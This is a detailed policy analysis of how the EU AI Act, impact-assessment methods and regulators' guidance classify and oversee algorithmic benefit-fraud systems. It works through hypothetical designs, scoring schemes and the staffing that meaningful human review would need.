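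A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, but using a claimant's records to predict whether she will commit fraud clearly is. The rule also covers profiling of staff. In one of the draft's examples, a tool that looks for unusual recruitment decisions is not exempt because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

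Providers can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. Suppose one program calculates how often travellers on each route overstay their visas, and a simple rule then applies those rates to named travellers and flags some for extra checks. Neither part would be high-risk alone, but the Commission would treat the combination as one high-risk system.

### Human review as a reason for exemption

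The European Commission accepts that the type and degree of human involvement may help a provider qualify for the exemption, but only as evidence of what task the system performs. A provider can't make a system qualify "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". These positions are consistent in principle, because moving from design B to design C changes the system's task, whereas hiring more officers under design B doesn't.

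Some of the draft's examples blur the distinction. Software that summarises medical reports for decisions on healthcare benefits is exempt, partly because the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A tool that transcribes and summarises conversations with benefits applicants is exempt insofar as the caseworker is present and can check the summary. In both examples the software would do the same work if nobody checked it, so the exemption seems to depend on the review.

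That is a weak basis for an exemption because human review can be unreliable. The hurried officer would read the summary, skip the reports and miss any explanation the summary left out. The provider, who classifies the system, may not know how little time the agency allows. An exempt system also doesn't have to meet the Act's other high-risk requirements, including human oversight, so the Act doesn't enforce the review that helped justify the exemption.

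Two people developing a broader tool for benefits caseworkers, with transcription and summary functions, told FRA they considered it high-risk because it would contribute to decisions. Their argument seems better, unless a provider can show that caseworkers check the summaries.

### The Fundamental Rights Agency's objections

FRA argued for a narrow exemption several months before the Commission published its draft. Its main reason is that a preparatory task can still affect the decision, because officials usually work with the information a system has selected or categorised. Its example is software that assesses an asylum seeker's speech to help establish where the person comes from. A provider might call this preparatory, since an official decides the claim later. But if biased software gets the origin wrong and nobody corrects it, the mistake could endanger the person's right to asylum.

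The European Commission's draft supports FRA's position on this example. It classes speech analysis as high-risk when officials use the result in deciding whether someone is eligible for asylum, so Germany's dialect estimates would probably count as high-risk.

The same objection applies to the transcripts, translations and neutral summaries of asylum interviews that the draft exempts. A translation can change the facts of a case without recommending anything. If the software translates "my cousin's village" as "my village", the applicant may appear to contradict an earlier statement, and an official who doesn't speak the language can't notice the mistake.

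FRA also objects to providers classifying their own systems. Its interviewees sometimes disagreed about the risk class of the same system. One thought a system was not high-risk because other measures had removed the risks, which is not a ground for exemption. Others pointed out that a person could override the result.

Providers who consider a system exempt must document why and register it in an EU database. But in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, the public can't see the entries, and providers don't have to register which condition they rely on or why. FRA wants the Commission to watch these areas closely and to consider deleting any condition that providers interpret too broadly. Amendments passed in 2026 kept registration mandatory but simplified the information providers must supply, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

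### The case for an exemption

Without an exemption, a program that finds duplicate attachments in visa files would face the same requirements as one that scores the applicants. The provider would have to set up a risk management system and design the program for human oversight, with little benefit to anyone's rights. The European Commission defends the exemption as a way to keep the rules proportionate to the risk. Authorities can review a provider's classification, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid those rules.

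FRA doesn't ask the Commission to abolish the exemption. The case for keeping it is convincing for tasks like finding duplicates, where an official can quickly check the result, but much less so for translations and summaries, since checking them properly can mean redoing the work. The draft would be stronger if it considered how easily the person relying on the output could detect a mistake.

### Classifying the three designs

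Designs A and B are both high-risk. The European Commission's draft includes a system that checks benefit applications for signs of fraud and flags some for a caseworker to investigate. That system is high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. Design B goes further and proposes the suspension. The exemption covers neither design, because the fraud score profiles claimants.

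Design C is high-risk too if it uses the same fraud model, even though an officer decides first. To qualify for the exemption, the agency would need a tool that compares completed decisions with earlier ones and does not evaluate claimants. For example, the tool might find that an officer suspended a payment over a missing rent receipt when the agency had normally sent a reminder. On the draft's reading, it would also have to:

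- wait until the officer had finished the assessment;
- explain the discrepancy as well as flagging it;
- avoid proposing a new outcome;
- leave any change to a person who reviews the evidence behind the original decision;
- avoid profiling the officers.

The results differ from those under data protection law:

| Design | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A | Solely automated | High-risk |
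| B with real review | Probably outside | High-risk |
| B with token review | Solely automated | High-risk |
| C with the fraud model | Outside | High-risk |
| C with a tool that only compares decisions | Outside | Probably exempt |

The AI Act therefore gives the agency no reason to hire a token reviewer to escape the high-risk class. But the class covers both a system that stops payments by itself and one in which careful officers reject most of the mistakes, so an assessor still has to compare the two.

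### Draft guidelines and delayed rules

The European Commission was supposed to issue its guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026. It published a draft on 19 May, and the consultation ran until 23 June, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The passages on human involvement could change because the guidelines are still a draft. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

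The high-risk rules are also delayed. The EU has adopted the AI part of its Digital Omnibus, but the proposed amendment to Article 22 is still under negotiation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, says that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities have made compliance harder than expected. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

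The rules for uses listed in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

Older systems may have longer to comply, because the Act's original text gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems already in use. In the meantime, design A is still subject to Article 22 of the GDPR.

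## How impact assessments score automation and opacity

Designs A and B are both high-risk under the AI Act, so an agency choosing between them needs a finer measure than the Act's risk classes. Article 27 requires public authorities and some private organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using most high-risk systems in Annex III. According to Ferrigno and colleagues, the assessment must describe how the organisation will use the system, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight measures, and what will happen if the harm occurs.

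The Act does not explain how to turn this information into a level of risk. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in the European Commission's original impact assessment of the Act or in its later guidelines. The Commission's AI Office was still developing a template for Article 27 when FRA published its report in December 2025. Other bodies and researchers have proposed their own methods, which treat automation and opacity quite differently.

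### The Council of Europe's questions

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2025) contains three lists of risk factors. They cover the setting in which an organisation will use a system, the way developers built it, and the way the organisation deploys it. The guidance is voluntary and awards no points. Three of its questions deal most directly with automation and opacity:

- C.5.1 concerns a high level of automation or "operational 'autonomy'". The risk is that a system deals with people without full human control, which can undermine their dignity and make it unclear who is responsible. The entry also warns that staff may rely on the output so heavily that human oversight becomes "illusory".
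- C.7.1 concerns how close the system is to a decision. The risk may be higher if the system takes decisions, reviews them or substantially informs them than if it gives only peripheral support.
- B.6.2 concerns techniques that are inherently hard to explain, predict or verify. People may then be unable to understand or challenge a result, and the system may behave in unexpected ways.

Automation and closeness to the decision are different properties. A chatbot that tells claimants when the office opens is highly automated but far from any decision about them. A risk score that a judge reads before sentencing involves much less automation, yet it may contribute to a prison sentence. Design A raises concern about both automation and closeness to the decision. Design B is less automated but almost as close to the decision, and even design C is relevant to C.7.1, because its model reviews officers'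 decisions.

The warning about illusory oversight is the most useful part of C.5.1. An agency might answer that design B is not highly automated because an officer approves every suspension. If that officer has 30 seconds per file, the answer is misleading, and C.5.1 gives the assessor a reason to investigate.

B.6.2 is less precise. Its examples are systems that give different outputs for the same input, models that produce probabilities, and models that keep changing, none of which is the same as being hard to explain. A deep network with fixed weights is opaque even though it always gives the same claim the same score. The general wording of B.6.2 covers it, but an assessor who relied on the examples might instead flag a readable logistic regression because it produces a probability.

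B.6.2 might also have missed the Dutch benefits model, a readable scorecard whose indicators the office did not show to its own officials. Question C.1.2, on profiling, would have been more helpful because the risks it lists include people not receiving the reasons for a result in plain language.

The Council of Europe also counts harm to the people who operate the system as a risk. Question C.3.1 mentions excessive surveillance, undue stress and the loss of professional autonomy. The hurried officer and the penalised officer could both complain of these, so an agency that adds human review under bad conditions may protect claimants a little while harming its staff.

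### From answers to a risk level

In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) proposed an earlier, more mechanical process, designed for the Council of Europe on behalf of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI. The process begins with a questionnaire whose template fills more than 130 pages. Simple conditional rules turn the answers into a report with a provisional risk level for the system and the rights and risk factors the project team should examine. The higher the level, the more the team should do to manage risks and consult the people affected.

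The 2025 lists have no such rules, although the Council of Europe suggests that the lists could become the basis for interactive tools. Under the lists alone, an agency that wants a low rating could acknowledge that its system is highly automated, close to the decision and hard to explain, and still conclude that the risk is low. Fixed rules make this harder and allow comparisons between projects, but whoever writes them has to decide in advance how much each answer should count in every setting, from a benefits office to a hospital.

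Leslie and colleagues treat the questionnaire as only part of the judgement. The team then assesses the severity of possible harms together with affected people, and builds an "assurance case", a structured argument that the system meets its goals, with evidence for each claim. An agency that cited its officers as protection would have to support that claim, and results from a planted-error test would be good evidence.

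### Canada's points and levels

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment goes furthest in turning answers into numbers. Under a directive issued in 2019, federal departments have to complete this questionnaire before they put an automated decision system into use. It covers systems that help officials decide as well as those that decide alone. Each risky answer adds points, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, gives one of four impact levels:

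| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical impact | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | The system alone |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A human makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A human makes the final decision |

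The questions on automation include whether the system fully or partly automates a decision, and whether it takes over work that requires judgement or discretion. A department's score also rises if the algorithm is secret or if its workings are hard to interpret or explain. The questionnaire therefore separates secrecy from complexity, unlike the Council of Europe's B.6.2.

The scores of designs A and B would depend mostly on answers that are the same for both, such as how vulnerable the claimants are and how a suspension affects them. Suppose, for illustration, that the maximum is 200 points and these shared answers produce 98. If full automation adds four points and partial automation adds two, design A scores 102 points (51 per cent) and is at level III, while design B scores 100 points (50 per cent) and is at level II.

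Design A is at level III, which requires a human to make the final decision, so the agency could not use it. Design B has a human making that decision, but it is at a level where the human is optional. If the agency then removed its officers, it would have design A again, at level III. The scoring protects claimants only if the agency repeats the assessment whenever it changes the design.

Safeguards can also lower the level. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points, it may take 15 per cent off its risk score. Design A's 102 points would fall to about 87, or 43 per cent, which is level II. The agency could then let the model suspend payments by itself. It might have earned the reduction with good consultation, a thorough audit trail and an appeal process, which are worth having but would not stop a wrongful suspension before the claimant's rent was due.

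Adding up points for automation and opacity also hides how the two interact. A model that nobody can explain adds the same number of points under either design, but under design B it also weakens the officer's review, because she can't see the reasoning she is supposed to check.

### Severity without points for automation

Malgieri and Santos leave likelihood aside and concentrate on severity. They argue that an assessor has to know what the interference is before estimating how likely it is. Their parameters fall into three groups:

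- Objective features of the infringement: how seriously the law treats it, whether it is reversible, how long it lasts, how widely it extends, and whether it breaks several rules at once.
- Perception: how serious the infringement seems to society, to the groups affected and to individuals.
- Consequences for people's lives: money, time, the number of people affected, reversibility and well-being.

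An assessor rates each parameter as low, medium or high and then judges the interference as a whole, because Malgieri and Santos reject a purely mathematical calculation.

None of the parameters covers automation or opacity. A design therefore doesn't score worse merely because it is automated, and the assessor has to show what the automation does to people. In one of the article's examples, an older person repeatedly tries to correct an internet bill through a chatbot and an automated phone system. The person loses time, becomes frustrated and may have to depend on relatives. Automation raises the severity because it prolongs the problem and makes it harder to fix.

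This approach prevents an assessor from penalising a technology out of habit. It deals less well with the argument from dignity, since a claimant judged only by a machine may lose neither time nor money. The assessor would have to account for the harm through claimants' perception of it, and claimants are likely to disagree about how much it matters.

Opacity also distorts assessments, because people can't object to something they don't know about. Malgieri and Santos cite guidance from the Danish Institute for Human Rights that people may be unaware of an interference with their rights. Dutch parents who did not know that nationality had raised their risk scores could not be indignant about it. An assessor who relied on the parents' feelings at the time would have rated the discrimination as less severe because the office had concealed it. It would be better to describe the system fully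 to people like them and then ask how serious they think the interference is.

### Hazards and responses

Ferrigno and colleagues, whose co-authors include the researcher Claudio Novelli, build on an earlier scenario method for the AI Act. It adapts a model from climate research that divides risk into four parts. In a flood, the hazard is the heavy rain, the exposure is the houses beside the river, the vulnerability is their weak foundations, and the response is the flood barrier. For AI, they work as follows:

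- Hazards include opaque models, biased data and mistakes in coding or supervision.
- Exposure covers the people and rights that the system could affect.
- Vulnerability includes poverty, poor health and limited education, as well as a lack of proper controls.
- Responses are existing protections, such as rules on data quality and human oversight.

Risk factors can make one another worse. Opacity may make a model hard to predict and therefore hard to manage. It can also worsen the harm from biased data, because people are less likely to notice the bias.

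In this method, likelihood depends on hazards and responses, while severity depends on hazards, exposure and vulnerability. Opacity can therefore raise both. Human oversight, as a response, lowers only the likelihood. The assessor then finds the risk category in a matrix:

| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
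| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

Suppose a serious harm is 50 per cent likely without review. If officers would prevent it 70 per cent of the time, the likelihood falls to 15 per cent and the category drops from high to minimal. If they would prevent it only 10 per cent of the time, the likelihood is 45 per cent and the category stays high. The category therefore depends on the officers' detection rate, which few agencies have measured.

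The score also depends on which event the assessor chooses, a problem that Gasiola and colleagues identified. If design A wrongly suspends 5 per cent of lawful claimants, the risk of this serious harm is rated minimal when the event is the suspension of one particular claimant, but unacceptable when the event is at least one wrongful suspension among all of them. An agency should have to use the same event for both designs, preferably one that reflects how many people will be affected.

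A second step tests whether the category is proportionate, with a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

$$W = \frac{I_x \times W_x}{C_y \times W_y}$$

Here x is the aim of the system, such as catching fraud, and y is the competing right. I is how much the safeguards limit the aim, C is how important protecting the right is in this scenario, and the two weights on the right-hand side are the general importance of the aim and the right. The suggested acceptable range for the result is 1 to 4.

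Automation affects the result through C. Suppose both general weights are 4 and the high-risk safeguards hold back fraud detection by 4. If protecting claimants under design B has an importance of 4, the result is 1, which is just acceptable. If design A raises that importance to 16, the result is 0.25, so the safeguards are too weak. The arithmetic makes the reasoning easy to follow, but the EU has no agreed numbers for the importance of catching fraud or of keeping someone housed, so two assessors could choose different weights and reach opposite results.

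### Does automation raise probability, severity or both?

The Council of Europe says in one passage that its risk factors affect the scope, scale, probability and reversibility of harm, and in another that they affect only probability. The broader account is more convincing, because automation can harm claimants in more than one way.

Automation raises the probability of harm when nobody stops a wrong result. In the earlier example with 100,000 lawful claimants, careful officers under design B reduced wrongful suspensions from 5,000 to 2,000, which lowered each claimant's risk from 5 to 2 per cent.

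The length of a wrongful suspension affects its severity. Suppose claimants under design A wait 40 days for a tribunal, while those under design B can persuade an officer to restore their payments in 10. Design A then causes 200,000 days without payment and design B causes 20,000. The total is ten times higher under design A because two and a half times as many people lose payments and each suspension lasts four times as long. The assessor should count both differences.

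Assessors can count probability twice when they treat the number of people affected as part of severity, as some methods do. Suppose a system could affect 100,000 claimants, and design A would wrongly suspend 5 per cent of them (5,000 people) while design B would wrongly suspend 2 per cent (2,000 people). Multiplying each probability by the number of people suspended gives 250 for A and 40 for B, so A appears more than six times as bad, although it wrongly suspends only two and a half times as many people. The assessor should multiply each probability by all 100,000 claimants, because the 5,000 and 2,000 already reflect the probabilities.

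Opacity also raises the probability of a wrongful suspension when it weakens an officer's review, and the severity when the claimant waits longer for her money because she can't find out what to dispute.

### The same officer counted twice

Counting an officer both as part of the design and as a safeguard can change an assessment a great deal. If M is the number of wrongful suspensions the model would cause alone and c is the share that officers catch, the correct and double-counted results are:

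$$R = M(1-c) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{double}} = M(1-c)^2$$

If a reviewing officer catches 60 per cent of 5,000 wrongful suspensions, 2,000 remain. An assessor who then subtracts another 60 per cent for "human oversight" reports only 800. That figure would be right if a second, equally good officer independently checked everything the first had let through. But the agency has only one officer, so the assessment counts the same review twice.

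An assessment can also make the opposite error and count the absence of an officer several times. Under the Council of Europe's lists, design A gets a worrying answer to C.5.1 because it is highly automated and to C.7.1 because it takes decisions directly. If it has no override, it also gets one to B.6.6, which concerns features for human review. These three answers largely reflect one fact, that no officer reviews the suspensions. The lists don't assign points, so they don't require anyone to count that fact three times, but an organisation that turned them into a scorecard could easily do so.

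The Canadian questionnaire has a similar overlap. Partial automation adds fewer risk points than full automation, and a department can also earn mitigation points for allowing staff to override the system. The overlap has a limited effect because mitigation counts only above the 80 per cent threshold and the deduction never exceeds 15 per cent.

In the scenario method, weak supervision could appear three times: as a hazard when supervisors make mistakes, as a vulnerability when controls are missing, and as a poor response. Malgieri and Santos describe a similar problem with legal rules. An organisation that fails to tell people they can withdraw consent may breach four provisions of the GDPR, but all four protect the same interest. They also cite a Court of Justice ruling that claimants should not be able to double-count their harm in this way.

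An assessor can avoid the problem by estimating the harm without officers and then subtracting their measured effect once, or by starting with the design as it operates, officers included, and giving credit only for additional measures. Both methods give 2,000 wrongful suspensions. The assessor may still credit one officer with two separate effects, for example if she prevents some suspensions and shortens others, provided that each effect is counted once and the agency has evidence for it.

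### How organisations assess these risks now

FRA's 38 interviews suggest that most organisations are far from making such calculations. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, FRA spoke to providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden about systems used in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. It found no structured assessment of fundamental rights among the developers and users, and low awareness of the different rights at stake, although some interviewees did investigate bias and discrimination.

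The interviewees rely heavily on human oversight, and double-counting and untested assumptions could do the most damage there. If an organisation hasn't separately estimated the risk without its staff's oversight, it can't know how much of that risk they remove, and it may assume that their presence is enough.

At the time, many interviewees were waiting for guidance. The duty to carry out these assessments did not yet apply, so the findings are not evidence that anyone broke the law. The 38 interviews also can't show how common each practice is across the EU. FRA held a few focus groups and interviews with people whose rights AI could affect, but these covered education, employment and law enforcement, not benefits or asylum.

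Several interviewees welcomed the Act. They thought it would help them assess risks and build better systems, and that common rules would prevent careful developers from losing out to careless ones.

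## What regulators require of the people who oversee AI systems

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, through Article 14 for providers and Article 26 for deployers. Neither article sets a minimum review time, and Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for some biometric systems. The EDPS and the Dutch data protection authority have published more detailed, non-binding guidance.

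### The abilities an overseer must have

Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a screen that shows the original records beside the score. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second review of large suspensions.

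The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

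Article 14 mentions automation bias particularly in connection with systems that, like design B, provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Design B therefore does not necessarily need less oversight than design A, even though it acts less autonomously. The article only requires that officers can remain aware of the bias, however, and an officer who has taken a course on it may still accept wrong scores.

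What counts as a "safe state" depends on the harm. For a factory robot it is probably a motionless arm, but for a fraud model it should mean that payments continue. If an officer found a fault and stopped design A, but its earlier faulty suspensions stayed in force, the affected claimants would be no safer.

### Two people for a biometric match

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

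A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4 per cent of them. The figure could stay close to 20 per cent if the same strong resemblance misleads them both.

The two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The wording doesn't limit this exception to emergencies, such as an urgent search for a kidnapped child, where it might be justified. The exception can therefore remove the second reviewer even when a false match could lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim.

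A benefits agency needs only one officer to approve a suspension under the Act, however much money the claimant would lose.

### The deployer's duty to staff the work

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use. Under paragraph 3, they remain free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

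The hurried officer may have the right qualifications, a training certificate and formal authority, and still have only 30 seconds per file. An inspector would have to argue that "necessary support" includes time. That would be easier to argue if the provider had stated in its instructions that a proper review takes about 20 minutes.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports that teams often assume that pointing to an organisational chart is enough. A chart doesn't show whether the person assigned the job can do it.

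### Standards in draft

Technical standards are supposed to give providers more detail. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German standards institute DIN's edition of a draft European standard on human oversight. It covers reaction times, overload, testing for automation bias and the independence of people who check biometric matches. It sets separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output.

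The draft is mainly for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service, so it will probably help more with the design of an officer's screen than with the size of her caseload. Its public enquiry closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. If the result is positive, the exceptional procedure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows the standards bodies to skip the formal vote and leave comments for the next version. A weakness pointed out during the enquiry could therefore remain in the first edition.

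### Twelve assumptions the EDPS rejects

In its 2025 paper, the EDPS rejects 12 common assumptions about human oversight. The two about the technology are that a system will operate in the conditions its designers expected and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. The three about operators are that they know what to do, are able to do it and have appropriate intentions.

The other seven concern how people and machines interact:

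- Automation does not influence human judgement.
- A decision is not automated if a human supervises the system.
- Operators have the authority to decide.
- People and machines work better together.
- Operators have suitable tools for overriding the system.
- Transparency and explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for a system's defects.

Each assumption can be true of a particular system, but the EDPS objects to organisations taking it for granted. To show that overseers may lack authority, it cites the algorithm that Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used to standardise grades in 2020. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

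The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation.

The paper also draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check the machine. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". This conclusion seems too pessimistic for a benefits officer who can telephone the claimant and learn facts missing from the model's data. It is much more convincing if the officer sees only that data and has to judge whether the model weighed thousands of past cases correctly.

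The EDPS concludes that oversight should complement sound design. In its view, organisations should reject some systems, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, instead of relying on reviewers to correct them.

### Presuming that a decision is automated

Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes "a presumption of automation by default", under which the organisation would treat the system as if it operated autonomously and apply effective oversight. The paper states that it does not interpret the law, so this presumption would not by itself bring design B under Article 22 of the GDPR.

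It could still lead the agency to test its model on the assumption that nobody would catch its mistakes, and perhaps to warn claimants before their payments stopped.

The proposal doesn't define heavy reliance. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The officers might have deferred to the system or independently agreed with it. Under a presumption of automation, the police would have to produce evidence of independent judgement, which seems fair because they hold the files.

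### From measures to a checklist

The measures in the 2025 paper include decent working conditions, enough time for review, training that uses past failures, interpretable models and regular external audits. The EDPS also recommends having two people review important decisions, either in sequence or in parallel. In parallel review, neither person knows the other's answer.

In May 2026 it turned much of this advice into a self-assessment for EU institutions. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* is expressly not a formal test of legal compliance. Its more demanding items include:

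- a maximum workload for each shift, with no other tasks during oversight;
- authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal;
- independent review by more than one person for high-impact decisions, such as withdrawing funds, with a procedure for settling disagreements;
- regular tests of how well operators decide without the system;
- planted anomalies, with records of how quickly and accurately operators respond;
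- a log of every override, and audits of a sample of decisions, such as 10 per cent;
- an investigation of the underlying causes when something goes wrong.

Some of these items are easy to satisfy on paper. For example, the hurried officer's 840 files a day would count as a maximum workload, because the checklist includes neither a specific limit nor a method for setting one.

The performance measures could also conflict. The EDPS suggests monitoring how often staff override the system, but warns that a system that needs frequent intervention should not be in production. A manager who wants to keep the system therefore has a reason to discourage overrides. The error detection rate, which the checklist also lists, is a safer measure because an officer can't improve it by agreeing with every output.

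### The Dutch questions about human intervention

The Dutch authority's guidance began as a consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention*, published in March 2025. It consists mostly of questions for the people who design a review process, such as whether reviewers can correct the algorithm's data, how many cases they assess each day, and whether they could make the decision without the algorithm.

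The draft pays particular attention to what reviewers see. A red fraud score can suggest guilt before the reviewer has read anything. An algorithm may flag an empty address field as suspicious when the address is being kept secret to protect the person. If no single reviewer understands both the subject and the algorithm, the draft suggests using a team whose members together understand both.

It also suggests mixing randomly chosen cases with those the algorithm selected, so that reviewers can't assume every file is suspicious. The agency could do this when it refers claims for investigation. Under design B, it would have to make sure that an officer's careless approval of a random file didn't stop a real payment.

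*Better decision-making with AI*, which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens released in final form in July 2025, covers people, technology and design, process, and governance. It leaves open when an outcome counts as a "decision" and when that outcome affects someone significantly.

The authority soon applied the guidance to the Dutch tax administration. *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that the administration had more than 100 tools for selecting cases, the oldest from the mid-1990s. The administration said more than three quarters of these tools involved human intervention. The authority replied that the administration still had to assess whether this intervention was meaningful.

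According to the letter, staff must be able to consider all relevant data, understand roughly how the tool selects cases, and override it when necessary. If time pressure or an unclear system prevents them from contributing meaningfully, the decision may still count as solely automated. Guidance that is formally voluntary can therefore influence how a regulator judges compliance with the GDPR.

In its response, the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) summarised the concern as being that human intervention was not always meaningful, or that the administration had not yet been able to demonstrate that it was. The authority asked for a plan by December 2025 to examine the tools and correct any problems.

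### The requirements compared

The column on the Dutch tool follows the consultation draft.

| | Articles 14 and 26 | EDPS checklist | Dutch tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to override or stop the system | The same, written into the job and free from reprisal | Formal power that staff feel free to use |
| Competence | "Necessary" competence and training | Qualifications in the field and training on known failures | Ability to make the decision, and a general grasp of the algorithm |
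| Time | Not mentioned | A maximum workload, with no figure | Enough for the decision, with no fixed amount |
| Information | Ability to interpret the output | Reasons in plain language and confidence scores | All relevant facts, including some the algorithm lacks |
| Incentives | Not mentioned | No reprisals for stopping the system | Attention to targets and punishment for mistakes |
| Proof | No test of the overseer's performance | Detection rates, planted errors and audits | Override rates and planted errors |

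The binding rules all require that the person overseeing an AI system be able to change its result, as do the ICO's draft criteria in Britain. They are weakest on time, incentives and proof, which would matter most to the officers who are hurried and penalised.

The Dutch draft treats override rates only as a starting point for investigation. It also recommends planting errors, which it calls "mystery shopping", according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*.

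### What an inspector could check

*How to Test for Compliance* describes a range of possible tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) is a position paper, and regulators have not settled which kind they will demand. Much of the useful evidence lies between these extremes and would cost the benefits agency little:

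| Requirement | What the agency could declare | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Officers may reject any suspension | Whether payment continues after an officer rejects a test case |
| Competence | Officers have completed a course | Whether they can explain the model's known weaknesses |
| Time | Officers have enough time | Paid review hours divided by the number of files |
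| Information | Officers consider the whole case | Whether their accounts can open the original records |
| Incentives | Nobody suffers for an override | Appraisals of officers who override often and rarely |
| Detection | Officers know about automation bias | How many planted errors they catch |

An inspector can't directly observe whether an officer "remains aware" of automation bias or has fitting intentions. The agency can only declare that the officer does, although the results in the last row would give indirect evidence. Appraisals also need careful interpretation, because an officer who often overrides the system may be bad at the job.

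### Staffing design B

Suppose the model proposes 12,000 suspensions a year and a proper review takes 20 minutes. The reviews then take 4,000 hours. Reviewing 300 planted files takes another 100 hours, and auditing a tenth of the real decisions at 15 minutes each takes 300, for a total of 4,400 hours. An officer who can spend five hours a day on this work for 200 days a year provides 1,000 hours, so the agency needs at least five officers.

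An agency that followed the EDPS's advice on withdrawing funds would have a second officer independently review every proposal. The second review adds 4,100 hours, including the planted files. If the officers disagree about one proposal in ten and a senior colleague takes half an hour to settle each disagreement, the agency needs another 600 hours. The total is 9,100 hours, which requires ten people.

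The additional 4,700 hours of work might be worthwhile. Suppose 600 of the proposals are wrongful and each officer would catch 60 per cent of them. One officer alone would leave 240 wrongful suspensions. A second officer would reduce that to 96 if the two officers' mistakes are unrelated and the senior colleague always upholds a correct objection. Preventing each wrongful suspension then takes about 33 hours. But if both officers tend to miss the same errors and the second catches only 24 more, it takes almost 200 hours. In that case, the agency might do better to give one officer more information.

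An inspector could begin with the payroll. If the agency employed only two officers for this work, they would have 2,000 hours for 12,000 files, or an average of at most 10 minutes per file. The inspector would then know, without watching them work, that a promise of 20 minutes per file was false.

For each proposal, the agency should record:

- the version of the model, its score and the reasons on the officer's screen;
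- which documents the officer opened, and when;
- the officer's decision and reasons;
- the second officer's answer, recorded before either sees the other's.

These records show what happened on the screen, but an officer can leave a file open for 20 minutes without reading it. The inspector should compare the records with the results for planted errors. The planted files must not lead to a real suspension, because the EDPS permits such tests only if they don't harm anyone.

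Deployers must keep a system's logs for at least six months, according to INNOQ's *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. If appeals can take longer than that, the agency should keep its review records for longer too, or the evidence may be gone when a claimant needs it.

### Do these duties shift the blame to staff?

Better records could make an officer easier to blame. If she approves a wrongful suspension and the file shows that she had training, authority and 20 minutes to review it, the agency can use each safeguard as evidence against her, even if the error was almost impossible to notice. She would then be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

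Articles 14 and 26 place the duties on providers and deployers, not on individual officers, but neither article prevents an employer from disciplining an officer who misses a mistake.

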